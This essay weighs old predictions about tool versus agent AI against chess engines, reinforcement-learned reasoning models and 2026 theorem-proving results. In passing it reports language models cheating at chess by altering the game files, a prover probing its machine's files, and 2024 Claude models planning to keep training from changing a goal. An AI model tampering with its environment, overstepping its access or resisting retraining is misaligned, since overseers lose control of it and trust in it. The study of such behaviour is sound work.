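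Yudkowsky's claims about search and display have held up well. Claude wrote hundreds of programs while working on the zeta function, as he expected a system doing original research would. His point about software in general was a poorer guide to AI, since the first widely used general AI products were advisers. He also thought it unlikely but not impossible that people could build a smarter-than-human oracle that didn't improve itself. Today's models gained their abilities without rewriting themselves, but none is smarter than people in every area, so that claim is still open.

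### The human bottleneck

From late 2022 to 2024, the best-known AI products worked much as Karnofsky had pictured. A person asked ChatGPT or one of its rivals a question, read the answer and decided what to do. The models were far more general than Google Maps and could discuss law, write code and translate, mostly without acting on anything. This should have surprised anyone who believed that general ability must bring agency with it. In a discussion 11 years after Karnofsky's essay, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one commenter credited Karnofsky with foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought that Gwern Branwen was winning in the end because developers were turning the models into agents as fast as they could.

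Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, had argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, with later additions) that tools would lose to agents commercially and would also be less intelligent. The commercial argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about bottlenecks. If a person takes up a share $h$ of the time a decision needs, and AI makes the rest $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by

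$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

which can never exceed $1/h$. When a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the algorithm can more than double its speed. As the software improves, the firm gains more by removing the person, even if the software is worse in some respects. The person also gets out of practice and becomes less useful as a check, like a driver who follows satellite navigation without thinking. And customers mostly want results. In Gwern's example, people don't want good advice about the route, they want to arrive without having driven.

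He acknowledged that law and the fear of rare disasters might slow this down. He also noted that the map program was less harmless than it looked. Thousands of drivers follow its suggestions, which changes the traffic, sometimes for the worse, and nobody has approved the total effect.

Drexler accepted the bottleneck argument for fast decisions such as missile guidance and trading. For strategic decisions, which have higher stakes and allow more time, he thought people would lose little by keeping control, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Amdahl's law supports him up to a point. If a board spends one week choosing a plan that takes 52 weeks to carry out, removing the board saves less than 2 percent of the total time. But if AI shortens the execution to a week, the board takes up half the time, and the argument for removing it becomes similar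 to the argument for removing a human trader. Drexler's position therefore depends on strategy staying slow even after everything else has sped up.

Developers have since moved toward agents. AutoGPT was an early experiment, and by 2026 Anthropic was offering Claude Code, the tool in which Claude did its zeta-function work with little human direction. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the trend to business sense and user demand, which is also Gwern's explanation. Gwern was right that the market would move toward agents. He also expected buyers to prefer agents systematically unless the agents were considerably worse. That is harder to judge, because people still ask chat models plenty of questions and one company's product is weak evidence about the rest of the market.

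Karnofsky's forecast is strictly untested, because nobody has built AGI as he defined it. As a looser forecast of how increasingly general software would behave, it held for about two years. Chat models showed that software can have broad ability and still only answer questions, as he had said and most of his opponents had not. He expected such software to remain the default, but it did not, in large part because of the race between developers, which he had dismissed.

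### Learning by acting

Gwern made a bolder prediction about intelligence, that training a system to choose actions would make it better even at tasks that call only for an answer. Yudkowsky had hinted at this idea before 2012 when he wrote that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, though Karnofsky found the passage vague. Gwern proposed some mechanisms by which this could work.

One of Gwern's reasons is that a learner that picks its own data needs less of it. For example, if points on a line from 0 to 1 are labelled "no" below some unknown cutoff and "yes" above it, locating the cutoff to within 1/1000 takes on the order of 1,000 randomly chosen labelled points. A learner that can choose its points needs about 10, because it can start in the middle and discard half the line after each answer. In general, the number of labels needed falls from the order of $1/\epsilon$ to $\log(1/\epsilon)$,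 where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. Real problems rarely give savings this large, but Gwern collected dozens of papers in which networks did better when they could choose something, such as which part of an input to focus on, how long to compute, or which examples to train on.

He also offered what he called a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act, and then it is a tool. The conclusion holds for the best possible systems, given enough data for the agent to learn when acting doesn't help, but it doesn't show which kind developers will find first or more cheaply.

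For several years the evidence went against Gwern's prediction. He had written that a tool only makes its best guess from a fixed data set, and that gathering more data probably wouldn't help much. But language models improved enormously as developers trained larger networks on more text, and pretraining involves no choice of actions. Gwern later added that imitating agents from recorded data is also a kind of reinforcement learning. This has some merit, but if learning from a fixed body of text counts as reinforcement learning, his prediction can hardly fail, so under the scoring rule the remark counts as a revision.

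A cleaner test came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its paper on a model called DeepSeek-R1. The researchers took DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, and trained it by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked solutions. They called the result R1-Zero. During training, they gave the model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and used simple rules to reward it for correct final answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. The rules did not grade the reasoning itself.

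The paper tracked the model's progress on the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam whose answers are whole numbers. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model solved 15.6 percent of the problems on a single attempt. By the end it solved 71.0 percent, and 86.7 percent when the researchers took the most common answer from many attempts. Its responses also grew longer during training, and it began to revisit its own steps. Exam problems may have leaked into the pretraining text, but the model's pretraining was the same before and after reinforcement learning, so a leak can't easily explain the rise.

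This strongly supports Gwern. His essay even describes the general method of treating outputs as actions and strengthening the ones that lead to reward. There is less support for his slogan that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems", because reinforcement learning worked on top of a model that had already learned mathematics from text. Gwern himself had called reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. His prediction about intelligence therefore did well on reasoning problems with checkable answers, but poorly on where most of the underlying knowledge would come from.

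R1-Zero can still be a tool in Karnofsky's sense. It takes a question and returns text, and someone has to read the text and decide what to do with it. A system can benefit from training by reinforcement learning without acting in the world.

### Goals that end with the task

Both of Gwern's predictions can come true while models have no goals that outlast an episode. He counts choosing which word of a sentence to concentrate on, and when to stop computing, as actions. Such choices improve answers, but they don't require a preference about what happens after the answer. R1-Zero's training scored each episode separately, so it did not directly favour planning past the end of one.

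Commercial demand for agents doesn't require them to have lasting goals. A customer who buys a coding agent wants it to get past errors and keep working until the program runs, and has no use for one that continues afterwards. When a scaffold keeps an agent working on a project over many episodes, the goal lasts as long as the saved notes and the user's instructions, and deleting them may be enough to end it.

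Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each optimised for a bounded task, including the task of developing new services. He argued that a translation system could benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but that if its training weighs efficiency as well as quality, it will use all its computation for translating. Soares had used curing cancer to show how a single agent with a broad goal might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Drexler applied the same reasoning there, and thought that developers would split the work into modelling, experiments, project management and so on, and that patients, doctors and regulators would oversee the parts as they do now.

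Training doesn't automatically make a model use computation efficiently. R1-Zero's reward included no penalty for computation, and training pushed it toward longer answers that used more. A more serious problem is that training on bounded tasks doesn't guarantee bounded goals. In 2024 experiments, Claude models planned past the end of an episode to keep training from changing a goal, which shows that a model can carry an aim from earlier training into an unrelated task. Drexler claimed only that such systems "need not" have open-ended goals, and chat models and R1-Zero are consistent with that.

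Drexler was less accurate about how the services would come about. He expected specialised systems to supply general ability by working together, but a single model learned to translate, write code and answer medical questions. He acknowledged this four years later and granted that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought. He had also argued that general, self-directed agents would offer no compelling value over a collection of services. That remains unsettled, because most agents on sale are the task-focused kind he counted as services. The test will be jobs with no natural end, such as running a company's supply chain for years. Drexler proposes that people divide such jobs into bounded pieces and keep the strategic choices for themselves, but nobody yet knows how much slower that will be than letting an agent run the whole job.

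## Chess and Go engines: strong search inside a closed domain

Chess and Go programs already provide the kind of bounded service that Drexler described. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and a year later DeepMind's AlphaZero, starting with only the rules, surpassed the strongest existing programs in both games. These programs choose moves by predicting their results, which makes them about the clearest examples of consequentialism in the AI sense that anyone has built, but anyone can switch one off in the middle of a game.

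### How an engine chooses a move

An engine treats a game as a tree, with the current position as the root and each legal move as a branch to a new position. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead (five by each side) would mean examining about $30^{10}$, or 590 trillion, positions. Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, examined about 70 million positions a second when DeepMind tested it in 2017. At that speed, the search would take more than three months. Engines therefore need a way to judge positions without playing them out, and a way to skip most of the tree.

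Deep Blue and its successors judged positions with a formula that people wrote. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the formula adds up features such as the pieces each side has, how freely they can move and how safe the king is, each multiplied by a weight. The program applies the formula to positions several moves ahead and works backward, assuming that both players will choose their best moves. For example, the opponent might have two replies to move A, which would leave the program with scores of 0.6 and 0.2, while the worst reply to move B leaves it with 0.4. The opponent would answer A with the second reply, so B is better. If the program looks at B first, it can drop A as soon as it finds the 0.2, because no other reply can make A worth more. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta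 pruning.

AlphaZero replaces the formula with a neural network, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. For a position $s$, the network returns a probability for each move, called the prior, and a value $v$, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program runs many simulations, each starting at the current position and moving down the tree until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program includes the estimate in the average for each move that led there.

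At each step down the tree, the program takes the move with the highest score, where the score of move $a$ in position $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the move's average value so far, $P$ is its prior, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the parent position and $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the move. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. In AlphaZero, $c$ grows slowly during the search, but a fixed value is enough to show how the rule works. AlphaGo also used this rule, according to *Monte Carlo Search Algorithms Discovering Monte Carlo Tree Search Exploration Terms* (2024).

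Let $c$ be 1, and suppose that the parent position has had 100 visits, so the square root is 10. Move A has an average value of 0.55, a prior of 0.4 and 60 visits. Move B has a value of 0.50, a prior of 0.3 and 15 visits. Their scores are

$$A:\; 0.55 + 0.4 \times \tfrac{10}{61} \approx 0.62 \qquad\qquad B:\; 0.50 + 0.3 \times \tfrac{10}{16} \approx 0.69$$

so the program examines B next, even though A looks better so far. If B's average stayed at 0.50 and no other move took a turn, B would get 11 more visits before A's score was higher again. If one of those visits turned up a strong reply for the opponent, B's average would drop and the search would go back to A sooner. When its time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

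AlphaZero learned its priors and values by playing against itself, starting with random moves. It ran 800 simulations before every move in a training game. Training then moved the network's priors closer to the search's visit counts and its values closer to the final results of the games. The improved network made later searches better, which in turn produced better training targets. After nine hours and 44 million games of chess, using about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish. It won 28 and drew the rest, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish.

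### The flipped board

In his 2023 post about long tasks, Soares used chess to illustrate what he calls wanting in the behaviourist sense, which means reliably reaching an outcome across varied starting points and obstacles, whatever happens inside the system. An engine that wins however you move reliably steers the board to checkmate, as if that were its goal.

One commenter replied that a chess program will do nothing if you flip the board over, swap the pieces in the middle of a game, or refuse to make its moves for it. It has no representation of the game as something happening in the real world. The commenter concluded that Soares had to accept either that engines want to win, in which case we can't infer anything about how an AI will behave in the real world from the fact that it wants something, or that AI can make long plans without wanting anything.

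Someone who knows that AlphaZero steers toward checkmate can predict that it will beat them without being able to predict any of its moves, so it is useful to describe it as wanting to win, but only within games of chess. To say that a system wants something in Soares's sense, we also have to say which obstacles it can get around, and for an engine these are the opponent's legal moves. Soares described the gap between chess programs and more general wanting as a matter of degree. That description works well on the board, where AlphaZero overcomes resistance that would defeat any person. But AlphaZero doesn't respond at all to resistance outside the game, and getting better at chess won't change that.

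AlphaZero's options, predictions and goal are all about board states. Its network chooses from 4,672 possible moves, each of which takes a piece from one square to another, and the program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero. None of these moves sends a message or runs a command. AlphaZero predicts the position after a move by applying the exact rules of chess. Its inputs are the last eight positions, the castling rights and a few counts, such as how often a position has occurred. They don't include the power supply, so no branch of the search tree contains a future in which someone has turned the machine off. The goal is the score that the rules give to the final position, which is a win, a draw or a loss.

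AlphaZero also plays under rules that Omohundro's chess robot would have resisted. Silver and colleagues set it to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5 percent, and during training they stopped very long games and scored them as draws. A robot that cared about winning and understood these rules would have had a reason to remove them.

Omohundro's reasoning about useful means does hold in chess. The features in Stockfish's formula include material, mobility and king safety, which are rough equivalents of resources, freedom to act and survival. Programmers rewarded them because they help with most ways of winning. AlphaZero had no such list, but it discovered the 12 most popular human openings on its own, and openings are largely about getting pieces into useful places and the king out of danger. Strong engines also treat pieces only as means, giving up valuable ones when their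 forecasts show that a sacrifice wins.

Programmers decide where the closed domain ends. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, AlphaZero, for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. But the search rule isn't specific to games. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, uses it without built-in rules for what each move will do. Instead, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, MuZero searches a tree of imagined actions whose results a trained network predicts. The same rule would work if the actions were purchases and the value were a company's profit, provided that something could predict the effects of each purchase. AlphaZero is harmless because the moves, forecasts and results that people connected to the rule all concern board games.

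### Strong play without a search tree

Programmers wrote AlphaZero's search, so anyone can read the code and see where the forecasting happens. Two 2024 studies examined chess networks without their search code, which is closer to the situation with language models.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, tested how much of an engine's search a network could absorb during training. The researchers, mostly from Google DeepMind, took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single machine about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the scores. The largest had 270 million parameters. To choose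 a move, the program predicts a score for every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without building a search tree.

The largest network earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, against people in fast games on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggested three reasons to explain the difference: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In the team's own tournament, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move was rated 412 points higher than the network, which by the usual formula means Stockfish would take about 91 percent of the points. The network solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions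 were in its training data, so it couldn't have memorised most of the answers.

The network had trouble finishing games it was winning. Stockfish's scores gave every forced checkmate 100 percent, so a mate in three and a mate in five looked equally good. The network sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or lost. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the network's top five moves all scored above 99 percent and Stockfish also rated them as winning. This shows that a system can choose good moves without steadily steering toward an outcome in the way Soares describes. Stockfish had worked out most of the consequences before the network played a game, much as natural selection produced the design of the spider's web.

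A network trained this way might still look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that at least one network does. The researchers studied the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, with the engine's external search switched off. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line, and removed those that a smaller network could solve or that Leela's network got wrong. This left about 22,500 puzzles where look-ahead seemed most likely.

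The researchers' main method was to run the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy with a different best move, for example one with a piece added. They then copied the network's internal activity for one square from the altered run into the original and measured how much less likely the right move became. The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, mattered much more than expected. In layer 10, replacing its activity cut the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 percent to 13. The average cut was 0.55 for the most sensitive of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle. A simple predictor trained on the network's activity identified the player's second move 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a predictor trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

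Jenner and colleagues traced part of the mechanism to an attention head, a component that moves information between squares. This head often moves information from the landing square of the later move to that of the immediate one. Setting a single attention value in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles. This makes it hard to argue that the network responds only to the look of the current position. They noted that they had shown look-ahead only along one line of play, in unusually tactical positions, and that the result is not direct evidence about language models.

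Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, although this depends heavily on the position. This is closer to search than the single line that Jenner and colleagues had tested. However, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, showed that the network doesn't always play the move its look-ahead finds. They read off the move that the network would choose at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move appeared in the middle layers, but later layers replaced it, usually with a quieter one.

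The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. In 97 percent of them, the part of the network that estimates who will win rated the position after the right move as better. About 87 percent of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers had learned a general preference for safe moves. When they adjusted the network's activity to weaken this preference, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar fault in a newer Leela network. In one position it gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent.

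These results give some support to the Arbital entry's warning that selection can produce real consequentialism. Leela's network learned look-ahead without anyone programming it in, because training rewarded it for matching the conclusions of a search. The results also weaken the picture of a mind organised around one goal, since habits sometimes override look-ahead in Leela's network. Look-ahead alone didn't make the network dangerous, because it can only output chess moves.

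### A general model told to win

A language model can also play chess inside a closed domain. Ruoss and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct by giving it the moves of a game as text and having it continue. It earned a rating of 1755 against other programs. Unlike a chess engine, the model had learned from text on all sorts of subjects, but in this test its output counted only as a chess move, so it could affect the game only by playing.

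Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, removed this restriction in early 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers told several models to win as Black against Stockfish and let them enter their moves through a computer's command line. This access let the models do more than make moves. TIME reported that the study covered seven models and that some of them altered the game instead of playing it when they seemed to be losing.

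According to Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 percent of its games and DeepSeek-R1 in 11 percent, in tests run from 10 January to 13 February. Only o1-preview succeeded, winning 6 percent of its games this way. No other model cheated unless the researchers prompted it to. People criticised the researchers' conclusions almost as soon as TIME published its story.

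The experiment was designed to make cheating possible and tempting, so the rates don't measure how often these models would cheat in ordinary use. The models had almost no chance of beating Stockfish honestly, and the instruction to win may have left it unclear whether changing the game was allowed. Even o1-preview didn't try to cheat in most games. An engine facing a much stronger opponent searches for the best legal move and loses. Some of the language models treated the game itself as something they could change, because they had more options than an engine and knew enough about computers to see that this was one of them.

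This is a small version of the steering around obstacles that Soares means. We can't infer much from it about lasting goals, though, because the goal came from the prompt and there is no sign that any model pursued it after the game. It's also unclear what kind of training led to the cheating. The results only partly fit the idea that training on outcomes teaches models to look for any route to the outcome. o1-preview and R1, which cheated without prompting, had gone through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, while GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cheated only when prompted, were older-style chat models. But o3-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview were also reasoning models, and they didn't cheat without prompting.

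### What carries over to wider domains

Chess engines are a counterexample to the simple claim that a program will start to gather resources or resist being switched off once it plans better than people. Chess programs have been better than the world champion since 1997 and have become much stronger, with no sign of either behaviour. But this wasn't quite what the classical writers claimed. Barnett and Gillen's hard tasks present new obstacles of many different kinds, whereas every obstacle in chess is a legal move. AlphaZero doesn't contradict Omohundro's prediction either, because the program can't represent being switched off.

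A closed domain requires a complete list of actions, an accurate way to predict their effects and an automatic test of success. Chess has all three because people invented it. Medicine is different because nobody has exact rules for how a drug will affect a patient, and a system running a whole drug programme would also have to predict what the people who can switch it off will do. If developers split up the work, as Drexler expected, they could still close off some of the parts. Richard Ngo has asked where the danger begins on a list of tasks that runs from chess to conquest. The answer probably depends partly on how much of each task people can close off in this way.

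The Palisade study suggests that the task alone doesn't determine whether a system is confined to a closed domain. Stockfish and o1-preview were playing the same game, but only o1-preview could act outside it. It also matters whether developers use a system built for the problem or a general model with tools. Formal mathematics is a good place to look for the difference. It has exact rules, and a computer can check proofs, so a theorem prover can be almost as closed as a chess engine. A language model that writes proofs has the same checker, but it has also learned about the world outside mathematics from text.

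## What Yudkowsky and Ngo predicted about theorem-proving machines

On 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, spent about three hours in a text chat arguing about whether people could keep advanced AI under control. Soares moderated, and MIRI published the log that November. Much of the conversation concerned machines that prove theorems. Both thought mathematics was one of the safer uses for a powerful AI, but they disagreed about what that implied for other work. No program could do much original mathematics at the time. Programs have since settled several famous problems, so we can test most of what Yudkowsky and Ngo said.

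### Ngo's question

Yudkowsky framed the discussion around a "pivotal act", a single feat powerful enough to stop others from building dangerous AI. He expected the first group with AGI to have three months to two years to perform one before too many others had systems that could destroy the world. He therefore wanted the least dangerous task that would suffice. Ngo thought that "solving intellectual problems" might be much safer than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world. He thought the danger arose when a problem required a powerful mind to think about subjects in which harmful strategies are easy to find.

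Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out AIs that make "dramatic progress in mathematics without killing us all". Yudkowsky said that it ruled out very little, but that he wouldn't know how to build such an AI without killing everybody. He said that if proving some theorem could save the world, theorem proving would immediately become the obvious line of research, but he knew of no such theorem.

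Ngo was more confident that an AI trained to prove theorems, perhaps with one part setting problems for another to solve, could go far beyond human level without having any goals about the real world. He took GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as some evidence for this, because it could do a number of reasoning tasks while not being very agentic. He would have been less optimistic if developers had been unable to get language models to reason without first training them on tasks in complex reinforcement-learning environments, because he would then have expected reasoning and goal-seeking to come together more often.

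Yudkowsky told Ngo that his estimate had a predictable bias, because someone who doesn't know what proving theorems takes will imagine that it is more separate from other abilities than it is. People prove theorems with brains that evolved for chipping stone axes and dealing with other people. If these tasks all use the same mental machinery, a machine that learned to prove theorems might also be good at manipulating people.

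### Deep and shallow patterns

Yudkowsky called this shared machinery "deep" problem-solving patterns. He found them hard to explain and said people might need homework exercises to see them. He described them most abstractly as searching for inputs that lead to high-scoring results, which is consequentialism in the AI sense. Deep patterns work in many domains because they don't depend on the details of any of them, whereas shallow patterns are memorised regularities that work on cases close to the training data. He thought GPT-3 consisted of an enormous number of interacting shallow patterns.

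Later in the chat, the two men agreed on a rough test. If a system has learned only shallow patterns, it should fail on an example slightly outside its training data. Yudkowsky started to say that a future GPT-4 might be able to calculate 27 times 18 but not the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres. He then conceded that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown that those two skills were close together.

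He illustrated deep patterns with a system that drives red cars. Nobody could train a system to drive red cars very well and find it unable to drive blue ones, because the skill has almost nothing to do with colour. The system might refuse to drive a blue car or simply never do it, and it wouldn't need to in order to drive red ones. But he claimed that a small change in what the system was aiming at would be enough to make it drive blue cars.

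Yudkowsky made an exception for some theorem provers. He supposed that aliens would save the world in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem about whole numbers that he described as "only mildly far out of human reach". He wasn't sure, but he thought it might then be possible to build a shallow mind that learned huge numbers of proof patterns through self-play. It would never grasp mathematics as abstractly as people do, but its wide memory and deep search might be enough. Ngo said he was thinking instead of a mind that understood mathematics more deeply than people do.

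Yudkowsky added that human mathematics is full of goals, since people prove smaller results on the way to bigger ones. An AI mathematician built more like GPT-3 would still need "some Alpha-Zero-like outer framework to supply the direction of search", but that framework might be powerful enough without being reflective, or able to reason about itself. He concluded that it would plausibly be much easier to build a machine "capable of superhuman formal theorem-proving but not agentic", though reality might turn out otherwise.

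Yudkowsky put limits on this concession. He thought a general intelligence at the level of a "village idiot" that had trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at the level of Einstein. He later said that the obvious successors to 2021 methods were very likely to generalise to taking over the world once they became "sufficiently superhuman" at anything. He expected this to happen more slowly, and at higher levels of ability, if the skill was theorem proving and developers kept the search separate from the pattern-recognising network.

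Yudkowsky also doubted that "Stack More Layers", his name for building ever larger versions of the same network, would by itself lead to a "GPT-6 which is a true AGI". This was partly because he thought training wasn't finding deep enough patterns, and partly because people couldn't make GPT-3 search further the way they could with MuZero. He expected that people could make the dangerous kind of AI search further by running longer loops on more processors.

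### Why science is riskier than mathematics

Ngo wanted AI to help with scientific problems, including making AI safe. Yudkowsky thought using it for science was much more dangerous than using it to prove theorems, and the two worked out three reasons why.

- A computer can check a formal proof, whereas people have to understand a scientific result and decide whether to believe it. This was Ngo's guess at Yudkowsky's view, and Yudkowsky accepted it as one factor.
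- Science involves making up hypotheses about the real world, so the AI has to model the real world in the first place.
- Much of science involves designing experiments, which means planning. The AI has to search for a set-up that will produce different results depending on which hypothesis is true.

Ngo replied that modelling the world and affecting it are both matters of degree. He said that some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics, and that an AI reading a file of results from a particle collider isn't much like an animal moving around. Yudkowsky agreed that analysing data from a collider the AI had neither built nor run was more dangerous than mathematics but perhaps less dangerous than active science. Ngo also suggested that an AI might do excellent work for a few hours or days and then lose track of what it was doing, because nobody had trained it to keep going for a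 month. Yudkowsky doubted that such limits would hold, recalling a language model that was trained with an attention window of about 380 tokens and worked with one of about 4,000.

### How AlphaProof works

Three years later, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) described AlphaProof, a theorem prover that couples a pretrained language model with the AlphaZero algorithm. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

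A Lean proof starts with the statement to prove, called the goal. Each step changes the goal or splits it into simpler ones, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. For example, to prove that $n^2$ is even when $n$ is even, we can write $n$ as $2k$, so the goal becomes "$(2k)^2$ is even". We then give $2k^2$ as half of $(2k)^2$, which leaves the equation $(2k)^2 = 2 \cdot 2k^2$ to prove. Finally, we tell Lean to do the algebra, which completes the proof.

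This makes proving look much like a one-player board game in which the goals are the position and the steps are the moves. According to the Lemmata newsletter article *AlphaProof and the IMO*, AlphaProof chooses its steps as AlphaZero chooses its moves, with a network guiding a tree search. Unlike in chess, a program can't list all the legal moves, because a step may contain any expression that Lean accepts. The language model has to suggest steps worth trying.

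To get enough practice problems, Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and trained on every proof that Lean accepted, which prepared it for harder problems. A bad translation could still be useful, because AlphaProof could learn from disproving a false statement. During the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof kept learning by making up variations of the contest problems and training on proofs of those until it could solve the originals. One problem took minutes, and others took up to three days.

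AlphaProof fits Yudkowsky's description of a safe prover very closely. A network recognises promising steps, a separate search supplies direction, and the system can act only by writing lines of Lean. It reached silver-medal standard, well short of superhuman. But Google DeepMind's later AlphaProof Nexus proved results about open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nexus can edit only the parts of a Lean file that people have marked, not the rest of the statement.

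Other provers are less confined. In tests for *h1* (2026), a paper on a newer prover, the model tried to explore the computer's files through Lean's interactive window. The researchers then told it that the environment was isolated, to discourage such attempts and save computation. The incident is minor, and looking for useful files is a sensible way to approach a hard problem. But a chess engine wouldn't do this, and the incident shows that checking answers with Lean doesn't confine the system searching for them.

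### Open problems in 2026

The 2026 results came mostly from general language models, trained on text about many subjects besides mathematics. The Erdős problems were an early target because there are hundreds of them and some had received little attention. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes #728 as the first Erdős problem that an AI solved autonomously and for which nobody could find an earlier solution. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument, and Aristotle, a Lean system, turned it into a formal proof on 6 January. The statement on the Erdős problems website was vague, so a person had to work out what Erdős had probably meant and prompt the model again.

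The claim to be first is debatable. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), DeepMind had already reported solving four Erdős problems autonomously in December 2025, using the agent Aletheia. One was problem 1051, from 1980, about when a certain infinite sum must be irrational. Separate software has since checked that proof in 8,513 lines of Lean. Other teams had results outside Erdős's list. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits the system AxiomProver with solving and formalising Fel's conjecture in algebra.

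The unit distance conjecture was much better known. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He had a simple upper limit. The points at distance one from a given point lie on a circle, and two such circles cross at most twice, so any two points have at most two neighbours in common. If each point has about $d$ neighbours, counting the pairs of neighbours gives

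$$n \cdot \frac{d^2}{2} \lesssim 2 \cdot \frac{n^2}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \lesssim \sqrt{2n}$$

and there are at most about $n^{3/2}$ unit pairs. The best arrangement he knew was a square grid, which gives $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ for some constant $c$. The exponent falls toward 1 as $n$ grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and OpenAI announced on 20 May that one of its models had found a counterexample.

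According to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), by a group including Noga Alon and Thomas Bloom, an internal OpenAI model produced the mathematics "in one shot". People then worked on the explanation with Codex, by then a coding agent. Alon, Bloom and their co-authors checked the argument and published a shorter, somewhat more general version. The survey *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) attributes the success to methods from a neighbouring part of algebraic number theory that specialists in this kind of problem hadn't usually used. Will Sawin soon found a better proof, and others are still improving the numbers, as in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026).

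In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns maps that take a point to another point by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never flattens anything, and the conjecture was that another polynomial map must then undo it. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives the counterexample in full. With $w$ short for $1+xy$, it comes to

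$$\begin{aligned} f_1 &= w^3 z + w\,(1+3w)\,y^2\\ f_2 &= y + 3x\left[w^2 z + (1+3w)\,y^2\right]\\ f_3 &= x\left(5 - 3w - x^2 z\right) \end{aligned}$$

The determinant is always $-2$, but the map sends three different points to the same point, so it has no inverse. At $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ almost every term vanishes and the result is $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. At $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, $w = -\tfrac12$, so $f_1 = -\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14$, and $f_2$ and $f_3$ are again zero. The third point is $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$. Anyone who knows school algebra can check these values, so there is no doubt about the result.

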